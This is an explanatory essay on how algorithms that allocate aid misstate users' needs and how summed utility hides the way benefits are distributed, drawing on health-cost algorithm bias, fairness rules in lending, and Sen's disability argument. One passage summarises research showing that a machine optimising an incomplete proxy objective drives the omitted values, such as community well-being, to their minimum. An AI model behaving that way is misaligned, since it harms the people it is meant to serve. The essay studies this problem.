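# Unknown User Needs and the Limits of Summed Utility in Algorithms Built for Social Benefit

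## Users, needs, utilities and the sum

Governments, charities and companies increasingly use algorithms to decide who gets help and how much. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) lists education, humanitarian response, housing assistance and financial inclusion among the areas where this happens. Such an algorithm uses a formula, called the objective, to score every possible decision, and searches for the one with the highest score. If the aim is to improve people's lives, the formula has to specify how much each person gains from each decision and how to combine those gains into one number, usually by adding them up.

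Both parts can go wrong. The designers may know exactly whom they are serving but have a poor idea of what those people need, so the gains they write down are wrong. The total doesn't reveal this error or show how unequally the gains are distributed. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about the remedy. Some would measure the gains better and still add them up. Others would divide equally, give extra weight to people who are badly off, or replace utility with needs and capabilities (a capability is a real opportunity to do or be something a person has reason to value). Their disagreement depends on a few terms, most of them from welfare economics, the study of how good economic outcomes are for the people who live with them.

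### Three steps to an objective

Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, set out the general recipe. The designer lists the people whom the decision affects, gives each of them a utility function (a formula that turns a decision into a number for how well that person does under it), and then picks a social welfare function, which turns everyone's numbers into one score. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the decision d that maximises

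W(U₁(d), U₂(d), …, Uₙ(d))

among all the decisions that the budget and other limits allow. Here d might be a list of how many dollars or hours each of n people gets, Uᵢ is the utility function of person i, and W is the social welfare function. A person's utility could in principle depend on what everybody receives, but Chen and Hooker say that it typically depends only on that person's own share.

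Chen and Hooker's running example is a bank that decides on mortgage applications. Choosing whose utility to count already takes judgement. The list could include the applicants, the bank, its stockholders and the community at large, but Chen and Hooker keep only the applicants, for simplicity. They let an applicant's utility depend on personal finances as well as the size of the loan, since a loan may do more for someone who is less well off. For other applications, they offer a few standard utility functions. Utility can equal the amount of the resource a person gets, or a fixed multiple of it. In health, it is often measured in quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by the person's health during them. A concave function, whose curve flattens out, fits better when each extra unit does less good than the one before. Each of these choices is a guess about people, and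 the computation will run even if the guess is wrong.

The users are all the people whose lives the algorithm's decisions affect, whether or not they operate it. If a housing program scores a tenant's application, the tenant is a user, even if only a caseworker sees the screen. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) make a related distinction between an AI system that pursues its operator's goals and one that considers the welfare of everyone it affects, and software meant for social benefit has to be the second kind.

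The sum may leave out some of the people affected. Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, warn that people weighing whether to replace factory workers with robots may count the owners, the shareholders and the buyers of cheaper goods, but forget the workers and everyone whose job depends on the workers' spending. Fixing this means adding the missing people to the sum, since knowing more about those already counted would not help.

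Even when the list is complete and the facts are known, people sometimes disagree about what should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* retells a case from the philosopher James Griffin, in which a group of scholars must choose between an extension to their library and exercise equipment for their health. The equipment has the better claim to be a need, but the scholars value the library more. They already know all this, so better measurement would not resolve the dispute.

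Unknown needs are a different problem from both of these. A city may know the name and address of every user, and have no dispute about what its service is for, but still not know how much the service would help each person. Jacobsen and Kohli model a situation close to this. Their administrator faces a fixed population of individuals, each with a welfare score between 0 and 1, and wants to maximise the sum of the scores. In one version of the model, the administrator has to pay to see a score out of the same budget that buys the aid, so finding out who needs help leaves less money for helping them. This is still a fairly easy version of the problem, because the score exists and can be bought. Real designers often have to use a proxy, something measurable such as cost or clicks.

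### Need, preference, choice and utility

A need is what a person requires to live adequately. David Wiggins, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that the needs that matter morally are for things people must have to avoid harm. David Miller counts it as harm when someone cannot live a minimally decent life in their own society, so food is a need everywhere and literacy is a need in any technologically advanced country. *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) argues that needing something means that the expected quality of one's life depends on it counterfactually, which is judged by comparing life with the thing to life without it. This comparison is difficult for a designer to make because nobody observes both lives.

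Brian Barry argued that "A needs X" is short for "A needs X in order to Y", and that all the moral interest lies in Y. Wiggins replied that for basic needs, the word "need" already includes the purpose, which is to avoid harm. Whoever is right, designers can usefully ask what a need is for. A programmer learns very little from "This person needs five hours of home help" without knowing whether the hours are for washing and cooking or for company. Philosophers also separate a need from its satisfiers, the particular things that meet it. Everyone may need recreation, but one person may get it from music and another from climbing mountains. A designer who is right about the general need can therefore still be wrong about what would meet it for a particular person.

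A preference ranks one outcome above another. People prefer many things they don't need, and they may not want what they do need. A choice is what a person does with the options available, and it leaves evidence that needs and preferences do not. HealthKnowledge's *Concepts of Need and Social Justice*, a public health teaching page, uses the term "expressed need" for a felt need that someone has acted on, such as going to the dentist with a toothache. Someone who stays at home with the same toothache has the same need, but it doesn't appear in appointment records.

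Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices. Korinek and Balwit explain that this should work because fully specifying an agent's goals and surroundings also determines its best actions (ties aside), so an observer can infer the goals from the actions. They add that it may fail with people, who have several conflicting goals that change over time, so their behaviour may not fit any utility function.

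Utility is the number that goes into the formula. In much of economics, it only records a person's preferences, with a higher number for an outcome they rank higher. An algorithm built to benefit people needs utility in a stronger sense, as a measure of how much good an outcome does. Underlying utility is how much an outcome actually benefits a given user, and assumed utility is the number or function that the designer uses in its place. The program only handles assumed utility, so the two can differ greatly without causing an error.

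A sum of health benefits also requires cardinal numbers, meaning numbers whose differences count as well as their order. *Needs and cost-effectiveness in health care priority setting* (Gustavsson and Tinghög, 2020) gives the example of a year in perfect health valued at 1, a year with angina at 0.6 and a year with severe depression at 0.2. If these values are cardinal, moving from depression to angina is worth exactly as much as moving from angina to perfect health. The gaps would mean nothing if the values only ranked the three states.

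### Two readings of need

"Help whoever needs it most" is ambiguous. Need can mean how far someone's life falls short of how they ought to be able to live, or how much help would improve it. Very often the same person has the greatest need in both senses, which is probably why people switch between them without noticing.

Herlitz (2016), in *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, describes a case in which the worse-off patient would benefit less from treatment. Anna has a spinal injury from a car accident. Without treatment she will be paralysed from the waist down, and with it she will recover completely. Ben has severe paranoid schizophrenia, cannot work, finds it very hard to form relationships, and would improve only slightly with treatment. For the sake of argument, Herlitz gives Anna a health shortfall of 20 and a capacity to benefit of 20, and Ben a shortfall of 50 and a capacity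 of 5. Ben is needier if need means being badly off, but Anna is needier if it means being able to benefit. Herlitz thinks that any sensible notion of health need must combine shortfall and capacity to benefit, and that sometimes there is no fact of the matter about whose need is greater.

The benefit reading is influential in health policy. HealthKnowledge reports that Britain's National Health Service often defines need as "capacity to benefit". The economist Anthony Culyer (2001) argues in *Equity* that need and ill health are not synonyms, because nobody can need care that would do them no good, however sick they are. But he doesn't quite equate need with capacity to benefit. He measures capacity to benefit by the health a person could gain, and need by the resources required to achieve all of that gain. Two of his imaginary patients, Charlie and Dawn, are equally ill, and doing all that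 can be done for either would take the same spending. It would restore Dawn to full health but improve Charlie's health only modestly. Their needs are equal by Culyer's definition, but Dawn's is greater if need simply means the size of the possible gain.

Gustavsson and Tinghög avoid some of the confusion by distinguishing health needs from health care needs. A health need is a gap between a person's current and desired health. A health care need exists only where some intervention could narrow that gap. Someone with an untreatable illness therefore has a health need but no health care need, and a hospital can use its budget to address only health care needs.

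In some models, there is no need to choose between the readings. Jacobsen and Kohli assume that aid raises everyone's welfare score by the same fixed amount, except that no score can go above 1. If the amount is 0.2, a person at 0.3 and a person at 0.6 both gain 0.2, while a person at 0.9 gains only 0.1. An administrator who helps people in order, starting with the worst off, therefore also produces the largest possible total gain. This result depends on the assumption that the same aid does the same good for nearly everyone. If a disability or a chronic illness makes help less effective for some people, the worst off may not be those who gain most.

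### The social welfare function

A social welfare function W(u₁, …, uₙ) combines one utility for each person into a single score. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, a 2018 paper on automated decisions, describes the purpose of such functions as ranking distributions of welfare across individuals as more or less desirable. One standard condition is that the score doesn't depend on who gets which utility. For example, an outcome that gives the first person 3 and the second person 7 gets the same score as one that swaps the two utilities.

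The utilitarian sum is the simplest function that meets the condition:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

The sum gives everyone's utility equal weight. If the population is fixed, the average ranks outcomes in the same order, since every total is divided by the same n. Other rules can rank outcomes differently using the same utilities. The maximin rule, for example, ranks outcomes only by their lowest utility. Burton and colleagues observe that computer scientists often use the sum as their measure of social welfare without considering other ways to think about social good.

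Adding utilities requires comparing benefits between people, because a gain of 3 for one person makes up for a loss of 2 to another only if a unit represents the same amount of benefit for both. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten does not change how that person ranks outcomes, but it can change which decision has the highest total. Economists have therefore tried to state formally when such comparisons are legitimate.

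### Ten hours of home help

In an invented example, a city service has 10 hours of home help to divide between two users, A and B, both of whom it knows. A's underlying utility is 4 times the square root of the hours A receives, and B's is 2 times the square root of the hours B receives, because B has a disability that makes each hour achieve less. Perhaps the helper spends much of the visit on lifting and equipment. The square root gives diminishing returns, so going from one hour to four only doubles the benefit. Both formulas are assumed to measure benefit on a common scale, which nobody could simply assume of real people.

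| Hours received | A's underlying utility | B's underlying utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 8.94 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 12.00 | 6.00 |

If the service gives each user 5 hours, A's utility is 8.94 and B's is 4.47, for a sum of 13.42 when added before rounding. B is needier in the sense of being badly off, with half of A's utility from the same amount of help, but A is needier in the sense of being able to benefit, since a sixth hour would add about 0.85 to A's utility and only about 0.43 to B's. Who is needier also depends on the starting division. If A has 1 hour and B has 9, their utilities are 4 and 6, so A is worse off and would also gain more from another hour.

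A reader who knows the 4 and the 2 can see all of this, but the service doesn't know them. It has two names, two addresses and 10 hours to hand out, and it must supply some number for each unknown value before the algorithm can run.

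## How designers who know the users misstate their utilities

The home-help service will probably take its utility figures from what it already has, such as last year's bills, a standard formula, a log of requests, an assessment form, or a staff member's opinion. Each of these can be misleading for a different reason, even when the service knows every user by name.

### A proxy in place of the need

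A patient's medical bills understate need if the patient had trouble getting care, because they record only the care received. They can still look like a reasonable measure of need, since sick people get more care and care costs money. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this understatement matters in a type of health program common in the United States.

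High-risk care management programs give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Ideally, the software would estimate how much each patient would gain from the program. Because that is hard, health systems assume that the patients with the greatest care needs will also benefit most, which merges the two readings of need. The software then uses the patient's total medical spending over the coming year, which appears in insurance data, in place of need.

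Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores that one widely used product gave to primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but did not use race. The hospital's system automatically put patients who scored above the 97th percentile forward for enrolment, and prompted the doctors of those above the 55th to consider it. Because the researchers had the medical records, they could compare patients with the same score by their later costs and by how ill they were.

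The software predicted patients' costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the scores were a poor measure of health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

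The difference came from spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. They had lower bills for specialists and surgery, and higher bills for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients, but their data do not show how much each contributes. Even if the scores had predicted cost perfectly, they would have had the same gap.

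The article's best-known figure is that, without the bias, the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers kept replacing a healthier White patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Changing only what the software predicts has a smaller effect. To measure it, they trained three new predictors in the same way on the hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the patients with the top 3% of scores.

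| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A designer could defend any of the three outcomes, and each predictor also predicts the other two fairly well. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last. Doctors' judgement corrected little of this difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores, and 29.2% if those with the worst predicted health had been picked.

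When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then changed the target from future cost to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the rest of the method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction reflects a change in whom the scores would favour, but how much the newly chosen patients would gain still depends on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

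Later work suggests that the case is typical. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) draw on their work with dozens of healthcare providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators to distinguish software that has the right target but misses it for some groups from software that has the wrong target. They found the wrong target far more common. A pulse oximeter that misjudges blood oxygen in Black patients has the right target, so an ordinary accuracy check can expose the fault, but the cost software would have passed the same check. They found similar substitutions outside medicine, where income was used in place of creditworthiness and arrests in place of criminality. This is one team's experience with its own partners, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in general.

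Milliman, which sells risk models, tested two of its own on Medicare patients and reported no indication of racial bias. The company has an obvious interest in that result, which is reassuring only if the test compared scores with illness, because the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would also have passed a test that compared scores with cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool called AEquity on health claims, using the same three outcomes as in the table. According to the study, the tool can identify the least biased outcome from a sample of only 1,024 patients, but someone still has to propose the outcomes to compare.

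### One function for everybody

Even a designer with a direct measure of illness has to decide what treating it is worth, and the easiest way is to give everyone the same formula. Medical screening works like this. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, explain that for screening without a limited supply, the risk threshold belongs at the point where the expected costs of screening equal its expected benefits. If a test costs the patient c, and finding the disease is worth b, then a patient whose chance of having the disease is p should take the test when

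p × b > c, or equivalently p > c/b.

Current American guidance recommends a blood test for diabetes when the estimated risk is above 1.5%. In a simple cost-benefit formula, that threshold implies that finding a case is worth about 67 times the cost of the test. If a worker loses a morning's pay to attend, and the test therefore costs them twice as much, their threshold should be 3%. At a risk of 2%, the software would recommend a test that isn't worth taking for that worker, even though its risk estimate is exactly right.

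But an error in the inputs doesn't always do much damage. Coots and colleagues used a national health survey of about 18,000 people to build two models of diabetes risk, one with race and ethnicity and one without. The model without them badly underestimated the risk for Asian people and overestimated it for White people. Yet including race and ethnicity raised total utility by only about 0.2%. Both models gave the same recommendation to 94% of people, and most of the rest were so close to the threshold for recommending a test that having one made little difference to them.

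This calculation also assumes the same cost and benefit for everyone, which Coots and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification for illustration. Someone at the common threshold may be far from the threshold that their own costs and benefits imply. The 0.2% therefore measures the damage from misjudging risk but not from misjudging what a test is worth to different people.

Misjudging worth can even hurt the people whom a rule is supposed to protect. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, show this in a model with a bank, a regulator and two groups of borrowers. A loan has an underlying utility v for each borrower, which can depend on the borrower's group, circumstances and eventual repayment. The regulator wants the two groups to do equally well but can't observe v, so it uses an assumed utility u. If c is the probability that a borrower gets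 a loan, the regulator requires

average of u × c in the first group = average of u × c in the second group.

The bank then picks the most profitable lending policy that satisfies this condition. Two popular fairness rules are special cases. If u is 1 for every loan, the bank must lend to the same share of each group, which is called demographic parity. If u counts only loans to people who will repay, scaled by how many such people each group has, the bank must lend to the same share of those people in each group, which is called equal opportunity.

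Suppose a loan is in fact worth the same to everyone, but the regulator imposes equal opportunity. The bank earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default, so it lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above two thirds. In Ben-Porat and colleagues' example, with 84 people in each group, the first group has 56 people who each have a 75% chance of repaying and 28 who each have a 25% chance, so the bank lends to the 56. In the second group, 28 people are certain to repay and 56 are certain to default, so the bank lends to the 28. The second group gets half as many loans and is therefore worse off.

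The regulator's measure puts the groups in the opposite order. On average, the first group contains 49 people who would repay, and 42 of them, or 86%, have loans. In the second group, all 28 people who would repay have loans. To equalise the rates, the bank could lend to the remaining 28 people in the first group, but it would collect 7 repayments and have 21 defaults, for a loss of 35. Turning away 4 reliable customers in the second group costs it only 4. So the bank cuts the second group's loans from 28 to 24 and gives the first group no additional loans.

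Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this kind of rule never lowers the welfare of the disadvantaged group if u and v agree about which group is disadvantaged before the rule applies. This is because the bank's most profitable common level of assumed welfare lies between the two groups' starting levels, so the group that looks worse off moves up and none of its members who already had a loan lose it. If u and v disagree, the rule treats the group that is really worse off as the privileged one, and that group's welfare either falls or stays the same.

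The regulator can therefore be quite wrong about the amounts as long as it ranks the two groups' welfare correctly. Suppose every assumed utility is within a factor of α of the true one. Each group's welfare could then be off by up to a factor of α, in opposite directions, so the ranking is correct when the assumed welfare of one group is more than α² times that of the other. With α = 1.5, a ratio above 2.25 is enough. These results assume a bank that knows everyone's repayment chances exactly and cares only about profit, so they don't carry over directly to a city service that chooses its own objective.

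Using the same formula for all users can misstate every user's utility. A's true utility is 4 times the square root of A's hours, and B's is 2 times the square root of B's hours. If the home-help service uses the midpoint, 3, for both, it will divide the 10 hours equally and credit each of them with a utility of 6.71. A's utility is actually 8.94 and B's is 4.47, so the two errors cancel in the total.

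### Behaviour read as benefit

A service can avoid using one formula for everyone by watching what each person does. Most recommendation systems do this, relying on the economists' idea of revealed preference, that people's choices show what they prefer. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, argue that designers take this idea too far when they treat behaviour as evidence both of what users would prefer on reflection and of what would improve their lives. The researchers don't blame profit alone, since governments and non-profits make the same mistake.

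One reason designers misstate users' utilities is that they infer them from choices, which depend on habit and circumstance. People save more for retirement when the contributions come out of future pay rises than when they come out of today's pay. An algorithm would infer that people like saving if its data came from the first arrangement, and that they don't if its data came from the second. Most smokers want to quit, but their purchases show only that they keep buying cigarettes.

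People also want incompatible things. Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow shows that the service recommends, according to Morewedge and colleagues, who describe this as a conflict between "wants" and "shoulds". In an invented example, each program has two values, its pull at the moment of choosing and its worth to the viewer on reflection. A documentary has a pull of 3 and a worth of 8, and a reality show has a pull of 7 and a worth of 2. The viewer follows the pull and watches the reality show. A designer who treats choices as utility ranks the two programs in the wrong order, and recommending more of what people watch makes the viewer worse off by the viewer's own standard. The viewing log would be a good guide if pull and worth ranked the programs the same way.

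A viewing log doesn't show whether a person is enjoying an extra hour or can't stop. Finding out takes an experiment, or at least a second kind of evidence. In one experiment that Morewedge and colleagues cite, researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported higher well-being and used Facebook 22% less afterwards. If time on Facebook had measured their benefit, they should have felt worse without it and then returned to their old level of use. The payment might explain why they felt better, but it can't easily explain why they used Facebook less once they were free to return. Most of their use continued, though, so the experiment suggests that part of the behaviour was habit but doesn't show that behaviour is worthless as evidence.

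The type of behaviour an algorithm is trained on matters too. Morewedge and colleagues describe an audit of two Facebook algorithms, one trained on what people looked at in their news feeds and the other on whom they added as friends. Scrolling takes less thought than choosing friends, and the algorithm trained on scrolling was more biased against people outside the user's own group.

The watch list isn't necessarily a better guide to what benefits a user than the streaming history. Someone who puts on a comedy after a hard day may be making a sensible choice, and their unwatched list of serious films may mostly reflect the person they would like to be. Morewedge and colleagues accept that users enjoy many of the recommendations and that people often can't explain their own preferences. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that when a person's choices and considered judgements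 conflict, a record of the choices alone isn't enough to determine what benefits them.

### Features missing from the list

An assessment form can be accurate and still leave out something that matters to the people who fill it in. For example, the Framingham Risk Score, one of the first tools for estimating heart risk, predicted only coronary heart disease. Doctors used such scores to decide who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs. As Coots and colleagues recount, the score predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well for Black patients, but they also had higher rates of heart failure, which it didn't cover. The pooled cohort equations, a later and widely used calculator, also left out heart failure. With either tool, a patient whose main risk was heart failure could get a low score even when the tool worked as intended. The American Heart Association eventually released a set of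 equations, called PREVENT, that includes heart failure.

Leaving something out of a utility function is worse when the algorithm also controls the resources that the omitted thing depends on. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about this, using a model in which a person cares about L attributes of the world and gains utility when any of them increases. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. The designer gives the machine a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine maximizes it.

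Their first theorem states that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the process would not have settled, because the machine could get a higher proxy score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem shows when disaster is guaranteed. If a missing attribute can fall far enough, the machine is certain to bring the person's utility down to any given level or below, however low, whichever attributes the proxy leaves out. This guarantee holds exactly when, for every utility level, the set of feasible states that give at least that much utility is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, this rules out a world where an endless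 supply of one good thing could keep making up for the loss of another.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content platform. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the four values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 respectively, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. The best possible outcome is 5 for each, a total of 20. A machine that maximises the proxy will raise revenue and engagement quality to about 7.07 each and reduce diversity and well-being to zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1. In Zhuang and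 Hadfield-Menell's simulation, true utility rose at first and fell later, so early results can make an incomplete objective look like a success.

The floor at zero limits the loss in this example, and many public services have similar limits. The home-help service has 10 hours, so no formula can take away more than that. If the formula counts cleaning and leaves out company, the worst it can do is turn every visit into cleaning. The theorem also assumes a machine that optimizes indefinitely, while a real agency may change its formula after a few months. The most useful lesson for such an agency is probably the first theorem's, that the formula loses least by taking resources for the listed attributes from the missing ones.

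### Speaking for people in another situation

Designers often fill gaps in a form by asking someone who seems likely to know, such as a caseworker, a panel of citizens or a sample of the public. These people may never have been in the users' position. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested how well people who don't claim welfare understand those who do.

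The researchers asked whether a public servant or an AI program should decide a benefit claim when the program is faster but wrongly rejects more people. In the first study, 987 Americans, about 20% of them claimants, rated 36 combinations of speed and error on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The program was one to six weeks faster than a human and made 5% to 30% more false rejections. The researchers randomly assigned claimants and non-claimants to answer either for themselves or as a member of the other group would.

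On average, people who answered for themselves accepted 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. Four out of five people in the sample don't claim benefits, so a designer who built that exchange rate into a welfare system would be relying mostly on non-claimants' preferences. Claimants were less willing to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale. Non-claimants who tried to answer as claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points, which is about the size of the gap, so their guesses were close to non-claimants' own preferences. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points, but this estimate is much less certain because the sample included so few claimants.

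A second study, in Britain, had 1,462 participants, nearly half of whom received Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. This time Dong and colleagues paid people for accurate guesses about the other group. Claimants were again less willing to let the AI decide, by 5.7 points. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, so even with money at stake they allowed for only about a quarter of the difference. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by 0.9 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a claimant, or expected to claim soon.

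In the third study, 800 American participants, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants cared about accuracy nearly as much as non-claimants did, but gave about half as much weight to speed. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both. Claimants judged the importance of speed to non-claimants fairly well, but underestimated the importance of accuracy to them by 8 percentage points. So claimants don't reliably judge the other group's preferences well, and the British study provides the clearest evidence of a one-sided misunderstanding.

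These gaps are modest on a 100-point scale, and they concern preferences, which may differ from what would benefit people. Still, non-claimants misjudged claimants in every study, and they erred in the same direction in the two that used the scale. A panel of well-meaning non-claimants would therefore tend to recommend more automation than claimants want, and adding more non-claimants wouldn't correct this bias.

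### Random errors and errors that follow disadvantage

The effect of adding more people depends on the kind of error. Write each person's assumed utility as the underlying utility plus an error:

assumed utility of person i = uᵢ + eᵢ

Suppose the designer's errors in estimating each person's utility are independent of one another and of everything else about the person, with an average of zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of 10. In a group of 100 people, the error in the group's average has a typical size of 10/√100, or 1. In a group of 10,000, it is 0.1. If the designer also understates the utility of every disabled user by 5, the average for disabled users will be about 5 too low, however many of them there are.

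Random errors still matter to individuals, since someone whose need a clerk mistypes may go without help, and another person getting too much does not make up for that. In a service with two users, the errors hardly average out. But random errors affect people regardless of how badly off they already were, and in a large population they rarely change which group appears worse off. Errors correlated with disadvantage can reverse which group appears worse off, and Ben-Porat and colleagues found that this order determines whether a protective rule helps or harms.

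The cost software made errors of this second kind. Black patients had consistently lower spending, so the difference remained when the manufacturer moved from one hospital's patients to 3.7 million people across the country. The missing heart failure had a similar effect, because the condition was more common among Black patients. Poor access to a service biases the numbers in the same direction almost by definition, since people who can't reach it generate fewer bills, visits and clicks than their needs would suggest.

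A designer can't tell the two kinds of error apart from the assumed utilities alone. Doing so requires a separate measurement of the same people, like the blood tests and diagnoses that Obermeyer and colleagues compared with the scores, but that measurement can have the same fault. Coots and colleagues warn that a diabetes model that relied on whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the disease could underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care. A count of chronic conditions from medical records also depends on diagnosis, so the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions may be too small.

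## What a sum of utilities conceals

Adding utilities loses information even when every one of them is correct. Suppose the home-help service learned A's and B's underlying utilities exactly. It could give each user 5 hours, for utilities of 8.94 and 4.47. It could also give A 9 hours and 48 minutes and B 12 minutes, for utilities of 12.52 and 0.89. The two plans have exactly the same total before rounding, about 13.42, so a service that compares plans by their sums has no reason to prefer either.

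Cutting B's help to 12 minutes moves 3.58 units of utility from B, who is already worse off, to A. If a and b are the two users' utilities and t is the amount that moves, the sum stays the same because

(a + t) + (b − t) = a + b.

It makes no difference how far apart the two users were to begin with, or which of them gains.

### The transfer principle

Economists use the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle to test whether a welfare function accounts for how utility is distributed. Adler (2013) states the principle formally in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*. A person with utility h loses an amount t, and a person with a lower utility l gains exactly t. Under the principle, the new distribution is better than the old one if nobody else's utility changes and the recipient does not end up ahead, which means h − t must be at least l + t.

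*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* applies this strict version to the benefits people get from automated decisions, and requires the welfare score to rise after such a transfer. A weaker version, which *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) mentions, requires only that the score doesn't fall. The utilitarian sum satisfies the principle weakly, as *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don't Add Up* (2020) notes. A transfer to the worse-off person leaves the sum unchanged, so a rule can meet the weak version and still score B's 12 minutes the same as an equal division.

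Failing the strict version of the principle is a fault only if the principle is right. Adler defends it by arguing that justice must weigh people's competing claims to be better off, and he limits it to cases where the worse-off person isn't to blame for being worse off. But he admits that the principle isn't clearly supported by another popular way of thinking about justice, which is to choose from behind a veil of ignorance. Someone who had an equal chance of being A or B, and cared only about expected utility, would expect a utility of 6.71 from each of the service's plans and could reasonably choose either.

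### Unequal hours and unequal utilities

If people are alike, the sum favours those who have little of a resource such as hours or money, because an extra hour usually does more good for someone with few hours than for someone with many. *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (Dalton, 1920) assumes that welfare can be added up, that income produces welfare in the same way for everyone, and that each extra pound does less good than the one before. On those assumptions, a fixed total income produces the most welfare when everyone has the same amount. Dalton compared unequal incomes to uneven rainfall, which matters to a farmer because it reduces the crop.

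Suppose two users each have a utility of 3 times the square root of their hours. If one has 9 hours and the other has 1, their utilities are 9 and 3, for a total of 12. Moving one hour from the first user to the second raises the total to 12.73, and dividing the hours equally raises it to 13.42. Dalton proposed measuring inequality by the ratio of the best possible total to the actual one, here 13.42/12, or about 1.12. In this example, the sum reflects the utility lost by dividing the hours unequally.

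But the utilities already include the diminishing returns. Once hours are converted to utilities, another unit of utility counts the same for the person who has the most as for the person who has the least. The sum can therefore reflect inequality in hours but not in utilities.

Dalton faced a problem similar to that of designers who don't know their users' needs. He admitted that nobody knew precisely how welfare depends on income, so he proposed the transfer principle as a test of inequality that didn't require that knowledge. But he assumed that the relation was the same for everyone. Sen (1979) explains in *Equality of What?* why this assumption matters. Maximising a sum equalises people's marginal utilities, the gain each would get from one more unit. If everyone has the same utility function, this also equalises their total utilities, which Sen calls "egalitarianism by serendipity".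 If people differ, equalising marginal utilities and equalising total utilities can require opposite divisions of the same resources.

### Sen's disability argument

A and B differ, so the service can't rely on that coincidence. If A receives x hours, B receives 10 − x, and the total is

4√x + 2√(10 − x).

An extra hour for A adds utility at a rate of 2/√x, and an extra hour for B at a rate of 1/√(10 − x). The total is largest where the two rates are equal, at x = 8. A then gets 8 hours and a utility of 11.31, and B gets 2 hours and a utility of 2.83, for a total of 14.14.

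Compared with equal shares, this split raises the total by only 0.73, since A gains 2.37 and B loses 1.64. With equal hours, B's disability left B with half of A's utility. Now B has a quarter of it, because B gets less from each hour and so also receives fewer hours.

Sen's case against utilitarianism has the same structure. He imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. A utilitarian dividing a fixed income between them would give the pleasure-wizard more, leaving the disabled person "doubly worse off". In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, his 1998 Nobel lecture, Sen describes the underlying problem as a lack of information, because a rule that uses only the total leaves out how utility is distributed.

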